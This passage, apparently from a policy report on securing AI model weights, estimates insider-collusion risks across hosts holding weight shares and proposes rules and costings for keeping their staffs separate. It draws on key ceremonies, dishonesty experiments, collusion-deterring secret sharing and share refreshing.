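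1 − 0.95⁷ − 7 × 0.05 × 0.95⁶ − 21 × 0.05² × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.0038, or 0.38%.

The subtracted terms are the probabilities that none, exactly one and exactly two are dishonest. Each of the two safes has two controllers, either of whom can open it. At least one of a pair is dishonest with probability 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. The group also needs an administrator and an internal witness. If there is only one candidate for each of these roles, the result is

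0.0038 × 0.0975² × 0.05² ≈ 0.00000009, or about 1 in 11 million.

PTI's statement doesn't give the number of candidates for the administrator and witness roles, and each extra candidate gives a thief another person to try to recruit. The thief can also choose between two sites, since each has a complete copy of the key. The table assumes that the same administrators and witnesses serve both sites.

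| Candidates for each of the two roles | Dishonest group at one given site | Dishonest group at either site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 11 million | 1 in 5.6 million |
| 2 | 1 in 2.9 million | 1 in 1.5 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 690,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 810,000 | 1 in 410,000 |

The claim therefore holds for a small staff but not for a slightly larger one. It also depends on staff not drilling the officers' deposit boxes. If they did, the probability of a dishonest group at one site would rise to about 1 in 42,000, even with only one candidate for each role.

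The result depends heavily on the 5% rate, which PTI does not explain. At 10%, the figure of 1 in 11 million becomes about 1 in 108,000, because the doubled rate applies to all seven places in the group. Background checks are a weak basis for choosing a rate. According to ASIS International's *Fraud Prevention Background Checks* (2026), 88% of employees who committed fraud had passed their pre-employment checks without a warning sign. A clean check therefore proves little about a particular custodian, although the figure doesn't measure how many dishonest applicants the checks kept out.

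### When one cause reaches everyone

Multiplying the probabilities that each custodian is dishonest is valid only if one custodian's dishonesty doesn't change the probability that the others are dishonest. An order from a director, a threat or a piece of false information can break that assumption by affecting several custodians at once. At Bybit, the signers all relied on the same interface, which showed them false information, so the safeguard failed although none of them was dishonest.

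Suppose some common cause defeats every custodian together with probability c, and otherwise they fail independently with probability p. The total risk is then

c + (1 − c) × p.

If c is 1 in 1,000 and p is 1 in 11 million, the total is about 1 in 1,000. Requiring four crypto officers instead of three would make p about 19 times smaller but would not noticeably change the total. Adding custodians reduces the total only if the common cause can't affect the new ones. A custodian with a different employer in a different country might help, but another colleague from the same department probably wouldn't.

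A common cause can greatly increase the risk of collusion without making everyone dishonest. Suppose 2% of a workplace's staff are dishonest in nine years out of ten, but bad management raises this to 32% in the tenth. The average is still 5%, but the probability of a dishonest group in PTI's ceremony, averaged over the ten years, is about 1 in 850, compared with 1 in 11 million if the rate were 5% every year. Almost all of the risk comes from the bad year, when the same conditions affect everyone.

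### Three hosts with 20 people each

The same method gives a rough estimate for model weights. Suppose three hosts hold one share each, a thief needs all three shares, and 20 people at each host can reach its share. If 5% of people are dishonest, the probability that a given host has at least one dishonest person is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The probability that all three do is 0.64³, or 26%. If every host has a two-person rule, the thief needs two dishonest people at each, and the probability falls to 1.8%.

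| People with access at each host | At least one dishonest person at all three | At least two at all three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 6.5% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 0.001% |

Cutting access from 20 people to five at each of three hosts reduces the probability of collusion from 26% to 1.2%. To get the same reduction by adding hosts, a company would need ten hosts with 20 people each, or 200 people with access instead of 15, and the scheme would have to require all ten shares. Five people per host may be enough, since a host with a two-person rule needs only four to cover any two absences.

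The choice of threshold also matters. In a 2-of-3 scheme with 20 people at each host, the probability that at least two hosts have a dishonest person is 71%. If the thief needs two dishonest people at each of two hosts, the probability falls to 17%.

Theft is less likely than the 26% chance that every host employs somebody dishonest, because three dishonest people who have never met would have to find each other, and asking around is dangerous. Suppose a dishonest administrator at host A approaches people at host B one at a time. If 5% would agree and half of those who refuse would report her, she has about a 10% chance of finding an accomplice before anyone reports her. She then has to do the same at host C, which brings her overall chance down to about 1%. The reporting rate is invented, so these results are only illustrative.

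An intelligence service has an easier task than dishonest employees who must find each other. It can recruit someone at each host separately and combine the shares itself, so its recruits need not know about one another. If someone at host B reports the approach, the service may still have its recruit at host A. The binomial estimate overstates the danger from dishonest employees acting on their own, but it may understate the danger from an outside organiser, partly because it leaves out honest employees whom somebody tricks or blackmails.

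### Evidence that dishonesty spreads

In January 2014 the US Air Force disclosed that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared the answers to a monthly proficiency test. It eventually implicated about 90 of the base's roughly 190 launch officers, some for cheating and others for knowing about it and not reporting it. If each officer had independently had a 5% chance of being dishonest, the expected number would have been about ten, and chance could not plausibly have produced 90. The officers were under the same pressure, because commanders treated near-perfect scores as a condition for promotion. Investigators discovered the cheating while looking into drug possession, not through a colleague's report.

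Sharing test answers is much less serious than stealing a weapon or a model, and many of these officers would presumably have refused to do either. But they had all passed the military's reliability screening, and the case shows that a rule can fail across a whole unit when its members come to see breaking it as normal.

Laboratory experiments can separate the influence of a partner from that of a shared workplace. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, paired German students at random. One student in each pair rolled a die in private and reported the number. The other saw the report, then rolled a second die in private and reported a number too. If the two reports matched, each student earned that number of euros; otherwise both earned nothing. Each pair played 20 rounds, and the experimenters paid for one of them.

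Honest pairs would have matched in 16.7% of rounds, but the 20 pairs reported matches in 81.5%. Students who rolled both dice themselves reported matches in 55%, so they cheated too, but less. In five pairs the first player reported a six every time, and in all five the second player reported a match every time. Among the other 15 pairs, only five second players reported a match every time.

These numbers are small, but much more evidence now exists. In *Collaborative Dishonesty*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021) combined data from 123 experimental treatments, covering 10,923 participants, and obtained the raw data for nearly all of them. Their analysis of the paired dice game covered 2,716 players. About 18% of first players reported a six in every round, and 33% of second players always reported a match. If partners had acted independently, both would have happened in about 6% of pairs,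 but both happened in 12%. When the first player always reported a six, 68% of second players always reported a match, compared with 26% otherwise.

Money may explain part of this link, since a second player who matches a six earns more than one who matches a two. The link doubles the probability of joint dishonesty, a far smaller increase than the one from 1 in 11 million to 1 in 850 in the workplace example. But it arose between strangers in 30 rounds or fewer, whereas custodians may work together for years. Leib and colleagues also found that lying increased as the game went on.

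Two of their other results are relevant to custody rules. Groups of three lied about as much as groups of two, but who was in the group seemed to matter. In one experiment, researchers sorted participants into those who tended to follow rules and those who tended to break them. On a scale from 0% (honesty) to 100% (the most profitable lie), pairs of rule-followers scored 16% and pairs of rule-breakers 41%.

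The experiments have serious limits as evidence about custodians. The meta-analysis included only games in which nobody punished lying, and the loss usually fell on the experimenter's budget. Groups lied less when a third party lost money, and less in field settings than in laboratories. Results also varied widely between games. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* notes that a replication of the paired game found a similar but smaller effect, which is useful because several papers in the field have been retracted over allegations of faked data. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* goes against part of the explanation because, according to its full title, commitment to another individual does not affect dishonesty. If so, a signed undertaking like the one payment firms require from key custodians may help, while loyalty between colleagues may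 matter less than the dice game suggests.

### Does a second pair of eyes help?

Requiring a second person's approval is often called the "four-eyes principle". In a bribery experiment published in 2011, the economist Jan Schickora had either one person or a pair play an official who could take a bribe. Pairs were more corrupt than individuals, and two people who decide together can talk each other into the profitable choice.

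An approver who gains nothing from approving is a better check. In one version of their dice game, Weisel and Shalvi paid the second player one euro per round whether or not the two players' reports matched. Matches fell from 81.5% of rounds to about 42%, still more than twice the rate expected from honest reports, so some second players lied purely for their partner's benefit.

For hosts of model weights, this favours an approver whose pay and promotion don't depend on the project that needs access. An engineer's teammate may want the model moved to new servers as much as she does, while someone from another department has less reason to hurry. Neither experiment tested approvers who could be fired or prosecuted for a wrong approval, as they could be at a host.

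*Occupational Fraud 2026* (Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, 2026) covers 2,402 investigated cases of people defrauding their own employers. The median loss was $55,000 with one perpetrator and $324,000 with three or more. Colluding employees may steal more because they can defeat controls that stop one person, but large thefts may also need more people. The data include only frauds that investigators found, so they can't show how often employees collude or how often a plot ends because someone refuses to join.

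The same cases suggest that recruiting accomplices is risky for a thief, because anyone approached could report the plan. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. But the typical fraud had lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, and a thief can copy a share of a model in far less time.

### Why extra guards can make things worse

In 2004 the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards at nuclear sites could reduce security in three ways. A new guard might be the insider who helps a thief. Guards may each relax because they expect the others to be watching. Managers who feel safer may take more risks elsewhere. In an extreme example of the danger from insiders, two of Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards assassinated her in 1984.

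In the three-host example, if each host hired ten more people to protect its share and gave them all access to it, the probability that every host had at least one dishonest person would rise from 26% to 48%. Adding guards who can't reach the share would not raise this probability. Adding a person whose approval is required on top of everyone else's would not raise it either, because a thief would have to persuade that person too. Before adding anyone, a host therefore needs to know whether the new person could help a thief get access or could only refuse it.

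A second reviewer can add no protection if each reviewer relies on the other to be careful. Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 80% of improper requests. If adding a second reviewer makes both less careful, so that each independently catches only half, together they catch 75%. Occasional test requests would show how carefully each reviewer checks, as a harmless test transaction could have done at Bybit.

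Sagan's third effect could apply to the whole scheme. A company that trusts the division of its weights might give more people access at each host, or loosen its limits on how much data may leave. His argument doesn't rule out extra protection, but a company has to check whether each addition changes how everyone else behaves.

### Making collusion provable

Under ordinary secret sharing, holders who pool their shares leave no trace the owner could use as proof. *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme to discourage this collusion, in which at least one colluder always ends up with evidence against another.

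The owner cannot reliably detect collusion by signing each share. Anyone caught with somebody else's signed share must have colluded, but colluders could remove the signatures before exchanging shares. They could also use multi-party computation to recover the secret without seeing each other's shares.

The scheme blocks this by making reconstruction depend on a huge number of hash calculations. One computer can do these quickly, but the scheme assumes that several computers running a multi-party computation can't. At least one colluder must therefore do them on their own machine, which gives them the material for a proof. They can send it to a "judge", such as a program that holds a deposit from every holder and confiscates the guilty holder's. Each colluder then has to worry that another will betray them. An honest holder is safe from false accusations, even if the owner and all the other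 holders conspire.

This scheme would be hard to use while running a model, because hosts of model weights compute on their shares all day, and the scheme forbids any joint computation that reveals something about the secret before an agreed time. It would be better suited to a divided backup or a divided encryption key.

In *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, Gong, Kate and colleagues make no assumption about how the holders collude. In their simplest design, the first holder to prove knowledge of the secret gets a reward, and all the others pay a penalty. Holders who don't expect to be first therefore have a reason not to collude. But if three holders collude in a 3-of-5 scheme, the two innocent holders also pay the penalty. This problem doesn't arise when rebuilding the secret takes every share, as in a 3-of-3 scheme, because every holder must have taken part.

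For other schemes, Gong and colleagues limit which groups can rebuild the secret. In an example with seven holders, only seven of the 35 groups of three can do so, and any two holders belong to exactly one of these seven groups, so if two colluders confess, the judge can identify the third. The restriction makes the secret easier to lose, because in the worst case three absent holders can block reconstruction, compared with five in an ordinary 3-of-7 scheme. In this small example, the design deters collusion only if no holder is willing to accept a loss to cause harm.

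Both approaches work only if the holders have something to lose. If a buyer offered $90 million for a stolen model and three hosts split it equally, a deposit of less than $30 million each would not deter them, even if punishment were certain. An established company could put up that much or might fear for its reputation, but an individual administrator could not afford such a deposit, and a spy acting on a government's orders might not care about losing it. Companies that were liable for their staff's actions would at least have a strong financial reason to supervise them.

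Deposits and rewards do not work against somebody who already has enough shares. Dziembowski and colleagues exclude this case because security is then impossible. For example, a contractor with access at two hosts in a 2-of-3 scheme needs no accomplice, so nobody could betray them. The hosts would have to keep their staffs separate for these measures to deter collusion.

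## Whether non-overlapping staff could be guaranteed across holders of weight shares

Deposits and rewards cannot deter a contractor who already has access to enough shares to reconstruct the weights, so the hosts of a divided model would have to make sure that no one has such access. They could prove that their staff lists have no names in common, but it would be much harder to prove that the lists include everyone with access to a share.

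### How the cases compare

| Case | What the parts are | How often staff use them | Whom the custodians work for | May one person reach two parts? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Knowledge of weaknesses (Sigma 14) and physical access | Whenever crews work on a weapon | US government | No | Each armed service tracks its own people |
| Navy cipher keys | Two combinations to one safe | Whenever staff handle keys | US Navy | No | Commanders |
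| Payment master keys | Components of one key | At set-up and after a failure | Payment firm or its contractors | Yes, if the parts are too few to rebuild the key | Outside assessors, every two years |
| Internet root key | Safe combinations, box keys and recovery shares | Four times a year | PTI and ICANN, plus outside volunteers | No, one trusted role each | An accounting firm every year, and anyone who watches the recordings |
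| Swiss online voting | Four servers and a cantonal component | During each vote | Swiss Post and the canton | No | Examiners working for the Federal Chancellery |
| IACR election | Three parts of a decryption key | Once per election | No common superior | No, one part per trustee | Public page showing which keys had arrived |
| Firefox measurements | Two shares of every answer | Constantly | ISRG and Mozilla | No published rule | No announced audit |
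| Ronin, before the theft | Nine keys, of which five were enough | Constantly | Sky Mavis and other operators | One company could use five | No effective review |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's models | Approvals for access to complete weights | Constantly | The developer and cloud companies | Irrelevant while every copy is complete | Mainly the developers |

Rules about staff tend to be strictest where staff use the secret least. None of these cases combines constant use with a published ban on one person having access to two parts, so hosts of weights would have no tested example to copy. Swiss online voting comes closest, because its servers stay online throughout a vote and its ban has no exception for technicians, yet six technicians had access to all four servers.

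### What a ceremony can and cannot control

The 2,048-bit root key takes up 256 bytes. The weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up about 810 gigabytes, roughly three billion times as much. PTI designed its signing system to need as little maintenance as possible, keeps it off every network and installs updates only after formal testing. Its staff therefore have little reason to touch the system between the four ceremonies each year.

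A host's share would be in the memory of many servers that have to stay connected to the other hosts. Engineers would update the software, on-call staff would deal with faults at night, and suppliers would replace broken parts. If a host restarted each of its 100 servers once a month and every restart needed a ceremony, it would hold 1,200 ceremonies a year, or more than three a day. The host would soon let software unlock the share automatically, and the custodians would approve that software instead of each restart.

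Ceremonies would still be useful when custodians unlock the key that encrypts a host's stored share, and when the developer first divides the weights. The developer has the complete model until it divides the weights, and any complete copy that remains afterward would let one employee bypass all the hosts. The developer could divide the weights in front of witnesses who sign a statement that it has destroyed the complete copies, though it would probably need the complete weights again to train the model further.

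A key ceremony does not constrain an engineer who logs in to a running server, so the hosts also need a rule about who may have a login.

### A draft rule for hosts

A rule put together from these cases might read as follows:

1. Nobody who can reach one host's share, or give others access to it, may do either at another host.
2. Nobody who has had such access may receive it at another host until all the hosts have refreshed their shares and erased the old ones.
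3. People with access at different hosts may not have a common manager at any level.
4. No supplier may have staff with access at more than one host.
5. Auditors may not have access to any share, and each host must have a different auditor.

The first clause follows the Swiss wording but adds people who can grant access, such as the owner of a cloud account. PTI's definition of trusted persons is similarly broad and includes any employee, contractor or consultant whose access could materially affect the key. An inspector can check login access fairly well because servers keep lists of accounts, but physical access is harder to check because a borrowed key leaves no record.

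The second clause is stricter than its model in the payment industry. *PIN Security Requirements* bars a former custodian from taking another part only if the two parts would be enough to form the key. An inspector needs old records to check past access. PTI keeps its audit records on site for at least a year and then archives them for at least ten, which would be more than enough. Hosts that refreshed their shares every month would need to check only the people who had access since the last refresh.

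Payment firms look only at direct managers, whereas the third clause covers the whole chain of command. The Swiss ordinance, issued by the Federal Chancellery (2022), requires independent "operation and supervision" of the voting components, yet it lets one company run four of them. Two hosts with the same parent company would automatically fail the draft rule. An inspector could usually find the shared parent in public company registers, but the registers would not show informal influence, such as a large investor's.

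The fourth clause is the hardest to word. It covers only suppliers whose staff can reach a share, and it should treat anyone who can change the software that handles a share as able to reach that share. Every host would break a ban on all common suppliers, because they would probably buy chips from the same manufacturer. The Swiss ordinance is also too broad. It requires operators to process all data in Switzerland, but Swiss Post keeps its source code on a service in the United States. Adamiste recorded the breach, judged it harmless and asked for no change. If hosts had many such breaches, their auditors would have to decide which ones mattered.

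Compliance with the fifth clause is easy to check, because there are few auditors and the hosts know their names.

### Declarations and inspections

The easiest check is to have everyone with access at one host sign a declaration that they have none at any other. This would catch some honest mistakes, since an engineer might remember an old login when she reads the form. It would not stop a spy, who would sign anyway, but it would make it easier to dismiss or sue someone who lied.

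Audits are better if the auditors look at more than documents. In August 2024, Adamiste examined new gateway servers at Swiss Post and recorded that the company enforced a two-person rule whenever it changed the voting servers. The evidence was the company's access policy, and the examiners saw nothing in operation except a demonstration by officials from the canton of Thurgau. Thirteen months later, the visit to the server room found a log with only one name in it. The results do not contradict each other, because the first examination concerned logins and the second concerned physical work, but only the visit tested whether staff followed the rule.

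An inspector could visit a weight host with little notice, record who is in the server room and check whether they are on the access list. Unlike comparing documents, this can reveal people the host forgot to list.

All the auditors would also have to count the same kinds of people. If host A lists cleaners who have keys to the server room and host B does not, a comparison will miss a cleaner who works at both. Payment assessors must use a common form, the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI PIN v3.0 ROC Reporting Template* (2019), which is more than 250 pages long. Auditors of weight hosts could use a much shorter form, as long as it defined access precisely.

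### Comparing lists without revealing them

Hosts may not want to show each other their lists of custodians, because a spy could use such a list to decide whom to recruit. Private set intersection is a cryptographic method that lets two hosts find the names they have in common without revealing the others.

Suppose host A lists Ana and Dan, and host B lists Dan and Eva. A public rule turns each name into a number: 5 for Ana, 7 for Dan and 9 for Eva. Host A chooses a secret power, 3, and host B chooses 11. Every result is the remainder after division by 101.

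1. Host A raises its numbers to the power of 3 and sends the results, 24 and 40, to host B.
2. Host B raises these to the power of 11 and returns 58 and 38, in the same order.
3. Host B raises its own numbers to the power of 11 and sends the results, 51 and 49, to host A.
4. Host A raises these to the power of 3 and gets 38 and 85.

The number 38 appears in both sets of results because applying the two powers in either order gives the same number. It matches the second name on host A's list, so host A learns that Dan works at both hosts. About host B's other staff, host A learns only that there is one person, whose number after both powers is 85. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, from which host A could not feasibly work back to Eva.

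The secret powers are essential because without them, host A could apply the public rule to every name in a professional directory and see which results matched the numbers it received.

Host A could still cheat by adding names to its list to find out whether those people work at host B. Each host's auditor could prevent this by certifying that host's list before the comparison. This would also help where no auditor sees both lists, as with PTI and Verisign, because the hosts could compare the certified lists without anyone seeing both.

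Three hosts need three such comparisons, and five hosts need ten. The hosts could use the same method to compare lists of managers and of suppliers' registration numbers, which would help check the third and fourth clauses.

### What a comparison would miss

The method finds only exact matches. If host A lists an employee as Dan Lee and host B lists the same person as Daniel Lee, the public rule gives two unrelated numbers and the hosts don't find the overlap. Passport numbers would be more reliable than names, but a person with two nationalities can have two passports, and a spy may have false papers.

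A host may also not know everyone who should be on its list. If a maintenance firm subcontracts a job, the host might record the firm's name and never learn who came. PTI uses contractors in trusted roles only in limited circumstances and holds them to the same standards as employees. Contractors who have not passed its background check may enter only under constant supervision. Hosts could refuse entry to anyone whose name they did not have in advance, though this would slow urgent repairs.

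A list of accounts would also omit a software supplier's engineers, who could reach every share through an unreviewed update. PTI has outside experts review the critical parts of the signing software it develops. Hosts that depend on the same supplier would need a similar review, and should count anyone who can release an unreviewed update as having access at every host.

Privacy law applies to these comparisons even though they disguise the names. In the European Union, disguised names generally still count as personal data for anyone who can link them to a person, so the hosts would need a legal basis for the comparison and would normally have to tell their staff about it.

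Employment and competition law could also make non-overlapping staff harder to guarantee. California voids most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor, and American authorities have prosecuted companies for agreeing not to hire each other's workers. The draft rule reduces this problem by restricting access to shares instead of restricting hiring. Host B could employ host A's former administrator immediately, as long as it kept her away from its share until the next refresh.

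A central registrar could avoid some of the technical problems by collecting all the lists. It could notice that Dan Lee and Daniel Lee had the same date of birth, and follow people as they moved between hosts. But its records would give a spy a complete list of people to recruit. If it could also approve staff, a corrupt registrar could place an accomplice at every host, so it should be able to refuse people but not appoint them. An auditor who inspected every host in person would create a similar problem, because they could physically reach every share.

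### How refreshing makes an old share useless

The earlier 2-of-3 example hid the secret 42 as the starting height of a line and gave hosts A, B and C the heights 59, 76 and 93. To refresh these shares, each host draws a random line that starts at zero and sends the other hosts its heights at their positions. Each host then adds everything it has received to its old share, along with the height of its own line. If the three lines rise by 5, 12 and 13 per step, together they rise by 30:

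| Host | Old share | Amount added | New share after wrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59 | 30 | 89 |
| B | 76 | 60 | 35 |
| C | 93 | 90 | 82 |

The added lines all start at zero, so the secret is still 42, and any two of the new shares recover it. Suppose an administrator copied the old share, 59, at host A, left, and later copies the new share, 35, at host B. The line through those two points starts at 83, not 42. As long as she doesn't know how much the shares changed, every value of the secret remains equally likely.

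*Hash function based secret sharing scheme designs* (2011) credits a method of this kind to Herzberg, Jarecki, Krawczyk and Yung, and describes a version in which a single dealer sends out the new shares. In *Pivot* (2026), every server contributes its own random values, so nobody has to trust a dealer. *ELSA* (2018) uses the technique for long-term storage of large datasets, so it is not limited to short keys.

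Erasing the old data is as important as adding the new. If host B kept a record that its share had gone up by 60, a new employee could subtract 60 from 35, wrap the result to recover the old share, 76, and combine it with 59 from host A to get 42. *Pivot* therefore has servers erase both the amounts they received and their old shares. A forgotten backup at host B would be just as dangerous, and a company that stores terabytes of data may have several such backups.

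Host A has to remove the departing administrator's access before the refresh, or she can copy the new share. The hosts must also switch to the new shares together, because a new share at one host doesn't work with an old share at another. *Pivot* keeps the old shares in use until the transition is complete. Hosts of a model could make the switch between two customers' requests.

Under this arrangement, an attacker has to reach enough hosts within one period between refreshes, as *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) explains for a shared signing key. The second clause of the draft rule then requires only a waiting period instead of a lifetime ban. IANA's policy treats a new root key as compromised if staff lose track of who has had the cards or backup devices that carry it between sites. A host that found a gap in its access records could similarly ask the others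 for an extra refresh that day.

Refreshing the shares does not protect against a contractor who has access at two hosts at once, because she can copy both new shares as easily as both old ones.

### What unextractable protocol models add

The much faster design from Long and colleagues gives each participant some of the model's actual layers and changes them regularly.

Suppose one participant's piece multiplies its input by 6 and the next participant's multiplies the result by 7, so together they multiply by 42. If the first participant doubles its number to 12 and the second halves its number to 3.5, together they still multiply by 42, but an old 6 combined with a new 3.5 gives only 21. In a real model, a random matrix takes the place of the 2, and both participants delete the matrix after use. For the 1-billion-parameter model in the tests, this matrix had 2,048 rows and columns, or about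 4.2 million numbers.

After 10,000 such changes, the models in the tests performed practically as well as before, although at lower numerical precision this required an extra high-precision copy on disk. With a change every 30 seconds, the method used about 10% more GPU memory and 0.1% more bandwidth.

A participant who knows the matrix used in the latest change can match pieces from just before and just after it, so new participants must wait two changes, or one minute, before they receive a piece. If hosts of a model used this method, the waiting period for someone who moved between hosts could in principle be just as short.

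The method also helps against false identities, a weak point of staff lists. Long and colleagues designed it to counter someone who repeatedly leaves and returns under a new name to collect a different piece each time. Pieces from different times don't fit together, so the protection doesn't depend on recognising that person.

However, mismatched pieces still have some value, unlike old secret shares. In tests on the 1-billion-parameter model, someone who had every piece, but from different times, could repair the model with about 60% of the computation needed to train it from scratch, a saving of up to 40%. If the same proportion held for GPT-4, which cost $78 million to train, a thief would save about $31 million, though nobody has tested this at such a scale.

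The security estimates also assume that most participants are honest, that an attacker controls only a small fraction of the machines and that the system assigns pieces at random. A maintenance contractor who serves every host doesn't fit these assumptions, because she can reach all the pieces at once. Hosts would therefore still need the first, third and fourth clauses of the draft rule. Long and colleagues ran their experiments on a single machine, so the overhead across real organisations is also uncertain.

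### A guarantee and a lower risk

Neither secret sharing nor a comparison of staff lists can guarantee that two hosts have no staff in common. Secret sharing guarantees only that too few shares from one period reveal nothing. A correctly run comparison guarantees that no identifier appears on both lists, but the same person could still work for both hosts if a list is incomplete or an identity is false.

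Inspections can make it less likely that an access list is incomplete, but they can't rule it out unless they cover everyone. Suppose 10% of the people who enter a server room are missing from the list. If an inspector checks 30 entrants at random, the probability that all of them are listed is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Finding no unlisted people in 30 checks is therefore good evidence that fewer than 10% are missing. Reaching the same confidence that fewer than 1% are missing takes about 300 such checks. The calculation also assumes that unlisted people don't know when to stay away to avoid an inspection.

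The draft rule would still probably prevent most accidental overlaps. A reviewer who asked the right questions could have found the hardware team at Swiss Post, Sky Mavis's leftover permission and Multichain's single cloud account. But the hosts might never detect a spy who used false papers to work at two of them.

The hosts could promise to keep their staffs separate and to pay damages if they failed, but damages would not recover stolen weights.

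A safer approach is to choose a threshold that protects the weights even if one overlap in staff goes undetected. In a 3-of-5 scheme, a person with access at two hosts still needs an accomplice at a third, and the model can still run if two hosts fail.

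## What separate staffs would cost

Three hosts that each kept two authorised people on duty day and night would need about 31 employees for a single post, which would cost roughly $6.5 million a year. A 3-of-5 scheme, which can tolerate one undetected overlap in staff, would need about 52. PTI keeps the root key's custodians separate at a lower cost, mainly because it uses the key for only 12 to 16 hours a year.

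### Staffing one post around the clock

A year has 8,760 hours. An employee who works 1,700 of them, after holidays, training and illness, covers about a fifth, so filling one post around the clock takes 5.2 people. Keeping two people on duty takes 10.3. Three hosts with no staff in common need three such teams, or 30.9 people.

PTI's accounts provide a realistic price. For the year to June 2025, PTI (2024) budgeted $4.0 million in personnel costs for its 19 dedicated employees, or about $211,000 each. This covers benefits as well as salaries. The table uses it as an illustration, for a model whose three shares are all needed to rebuild the weights:

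| Who is on duty | People employed | Cost per year | Effective threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One administrator for all three hosts | 5.2 | $1.1 million | 1 |
| One pair for all three hosts | 10.3 | $2.2 million | 2 |
| A separate administrator at each host | 15.5 | $3.3 million | 3 |
| A separate pair at each host | 30.9 | $6.5 million | 6 |

In all four arrangements, the effective threshold equals the number of people on duty at any moment. Making a thief need one more accomplice therefore costs about $1.1 million a year. If the hosts already have a two-person rule, replacing one shared team with three separate ones costs $4.3 million a year.

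The real cost could easily be higher. Engineers who can maintain a frontier model may earn more than PTI's staff, and a host might need separate posts for servers, networks and security. Three posts at each host would require 93 people and cost $19.5 million. The figures also exclude buildings, vetting and the separate maintenance firms that the draft rule requires.

Constant cover also gives about ten people access at each host, which raises the probability of collusion. A host could avoid this by having people without access watch for faults at night and call two administrators when they find one, though night repairs would start later. The 12 administrators needed to cover any two absences would cost $2.5 million a year, not counting the night watch.

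### What the root key's accounts show

The budget for the whole IANA function, which also covers internet addresses and technical registries, was $12.1 million for the year to June 2026, according to ICANN's *IANA FY26 Operating Plan and Budget*. PTI accounted for $11.7 million of this, including $7.6 million for personnel and $1.9 million for professional services. The budget paid for the equivalent of 24.6 full-time staff, fewer than the 31 people needed to fill one post at three hosts.

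PTI and ICANN do not publish the cost of the key ceremonies separately. ICANN's *Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) FY26 Q3 Management Financials (Unaudited)* (2026) and PTI's budget show which other costs they combine it with:

| Cost | Where it appears | What else that line covers |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who run or support ceremonies | Personnel, at both PTI and ICANN | All other IANA work |
| Rent for the two sites | Administration | Office rent, software licences and supplies |
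| Replacing the sites' equipment | Capital | Other servers and computers |
| Audits | Professional services | Software development and security testing |
| Volunteers' travel | No line of its own | |

The accounts do allow an upper limit on the cost of a ceremony. PTI budgeted $5.0 million for its work on domain names, which includes the ceremonies, in the year to June 2025. Four ceremonies a year therefore cost less than $1.25 million each, and probably far less, because the same money pays for handling every change to the root's records. PTI can also spend less than it budgets, as it did in the nine months to March 2026, when its dedicated costs were $1.0 million lower than planned, partly because it employed fewer people.

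### What the volunteers contribute

Each crypto officer attends one or two ceremonies a year. A typical ceremony takes three or four hours, according to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*, but attending one takes three or four days. Officers arrive a day or two early, keep the day after the ceremony free in case of problems and then travel home.

PTI's volunteers paid for their own travel from 2010 until 2014. According to IANA's *Travel Support for Trusted Community Representatives*, ICANN now offers an economy-class ticket, a hotel room, a $300 stipend and up to $200 towards a visa. If all seven officers of a site attended all four ceremonies each year, their stipends would total $8,400 a year. At four days per trip, they would also give 112 days a year, which would cost about $110,000 at the rate PTI pays its own staff.

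The volunteers also have obligations between ceremonies. IANA asks them in *Trusted Community Representative Roles* to keep their passports and visas valid and to provide documents for a background check every five years. Recovery key share holders must also travel to a ceremony every five years to test or update their cards. In an emergency, PTI expects to hold a ceremony about 48 to 72 hours after announcing it.

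Even routine attendance takes planning. PTI typically announces dates four months ahead, and a late cancellation may force it to postpone the ceremony. IANA would rather have an officer decline than accept and then cancel, and it may dismiss an officer who cannot attend at least one ceremony a year.

Volunteers could help hosts of model weights with rare tasks, such as witnessing the division of the weights, but they could not restart servers at night. A host with 99.5% availability can be down for about 44 hours a year, so a single 72-hour wait for an outside custodian would exceed that limit.

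### Nuclear fuel plants

In 2011, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites in the United States, proposed a two-person rule for handling sensitive nuclear material. They estimated that the rule would cost $165,000 at three sites that made or would make fuel from weapon-usable material, and about $550,000 at eight less sensitive sites, including uranium enrichment plants (Lyman 2013, *The NRC and Nuclear Terrorism*). These figures do not cover nuclear power stations.

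The estimates work out at $55,000 to $69,000 per site, although Lyman does not specify whether the costs would recur. Keeping a second person on duty around the clock would cost a model-weight host about $1.1 million a year. The estimates per site are probably lower because the NRC's rule applied to particular tasks, such as moving material, sealing containers and taking inventories. A fuel plant can schedule these tasks for when two qualified people are already at work. Hosts could also save money by requiring a pair only for work that could expose a share, provided nobody could reach the share alone at other times.

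The NRC never adopted the proposal. Licensed companies worried about its impact, and two commissioners questioned its value. In 2013 the commission told its staff either to do a cost-benefit analysis or to drop the two-person rule from a wider set of changes, and the staff postponed it indefinitely. Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argues that no sensible calculation can put a price on preventing the theft of enough material for a nuclear weapon.

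A company can avoid part of this difficulty by calculating how much separate teams would have to reduce the risk of theft to justify their cost. They cost $4.3 million a year more than a shared team. If a stolen model would cost the company $78 million, the training cost of GPT-4, separation pays for itself if it lowers the annual probability of theft by 5.6 percentage points. If the theft would do $1 billion of harm, a reduction of 0.43 points is enough. The company pays for separation, but much of the harm from a theft could fall on other people, so it may spend less than would be best for society.

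### Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens

Someone sent anthrax spores through the American mail in 2001, infecting 22 people and killing five. The investigation focused on American scientists, and the government later asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) how to ensure that people with access to dangerous pathogens were reliable. The board considered a national programme like the one for nuclear weapons, which could include medical examinations, psychological tests and lie detectors.

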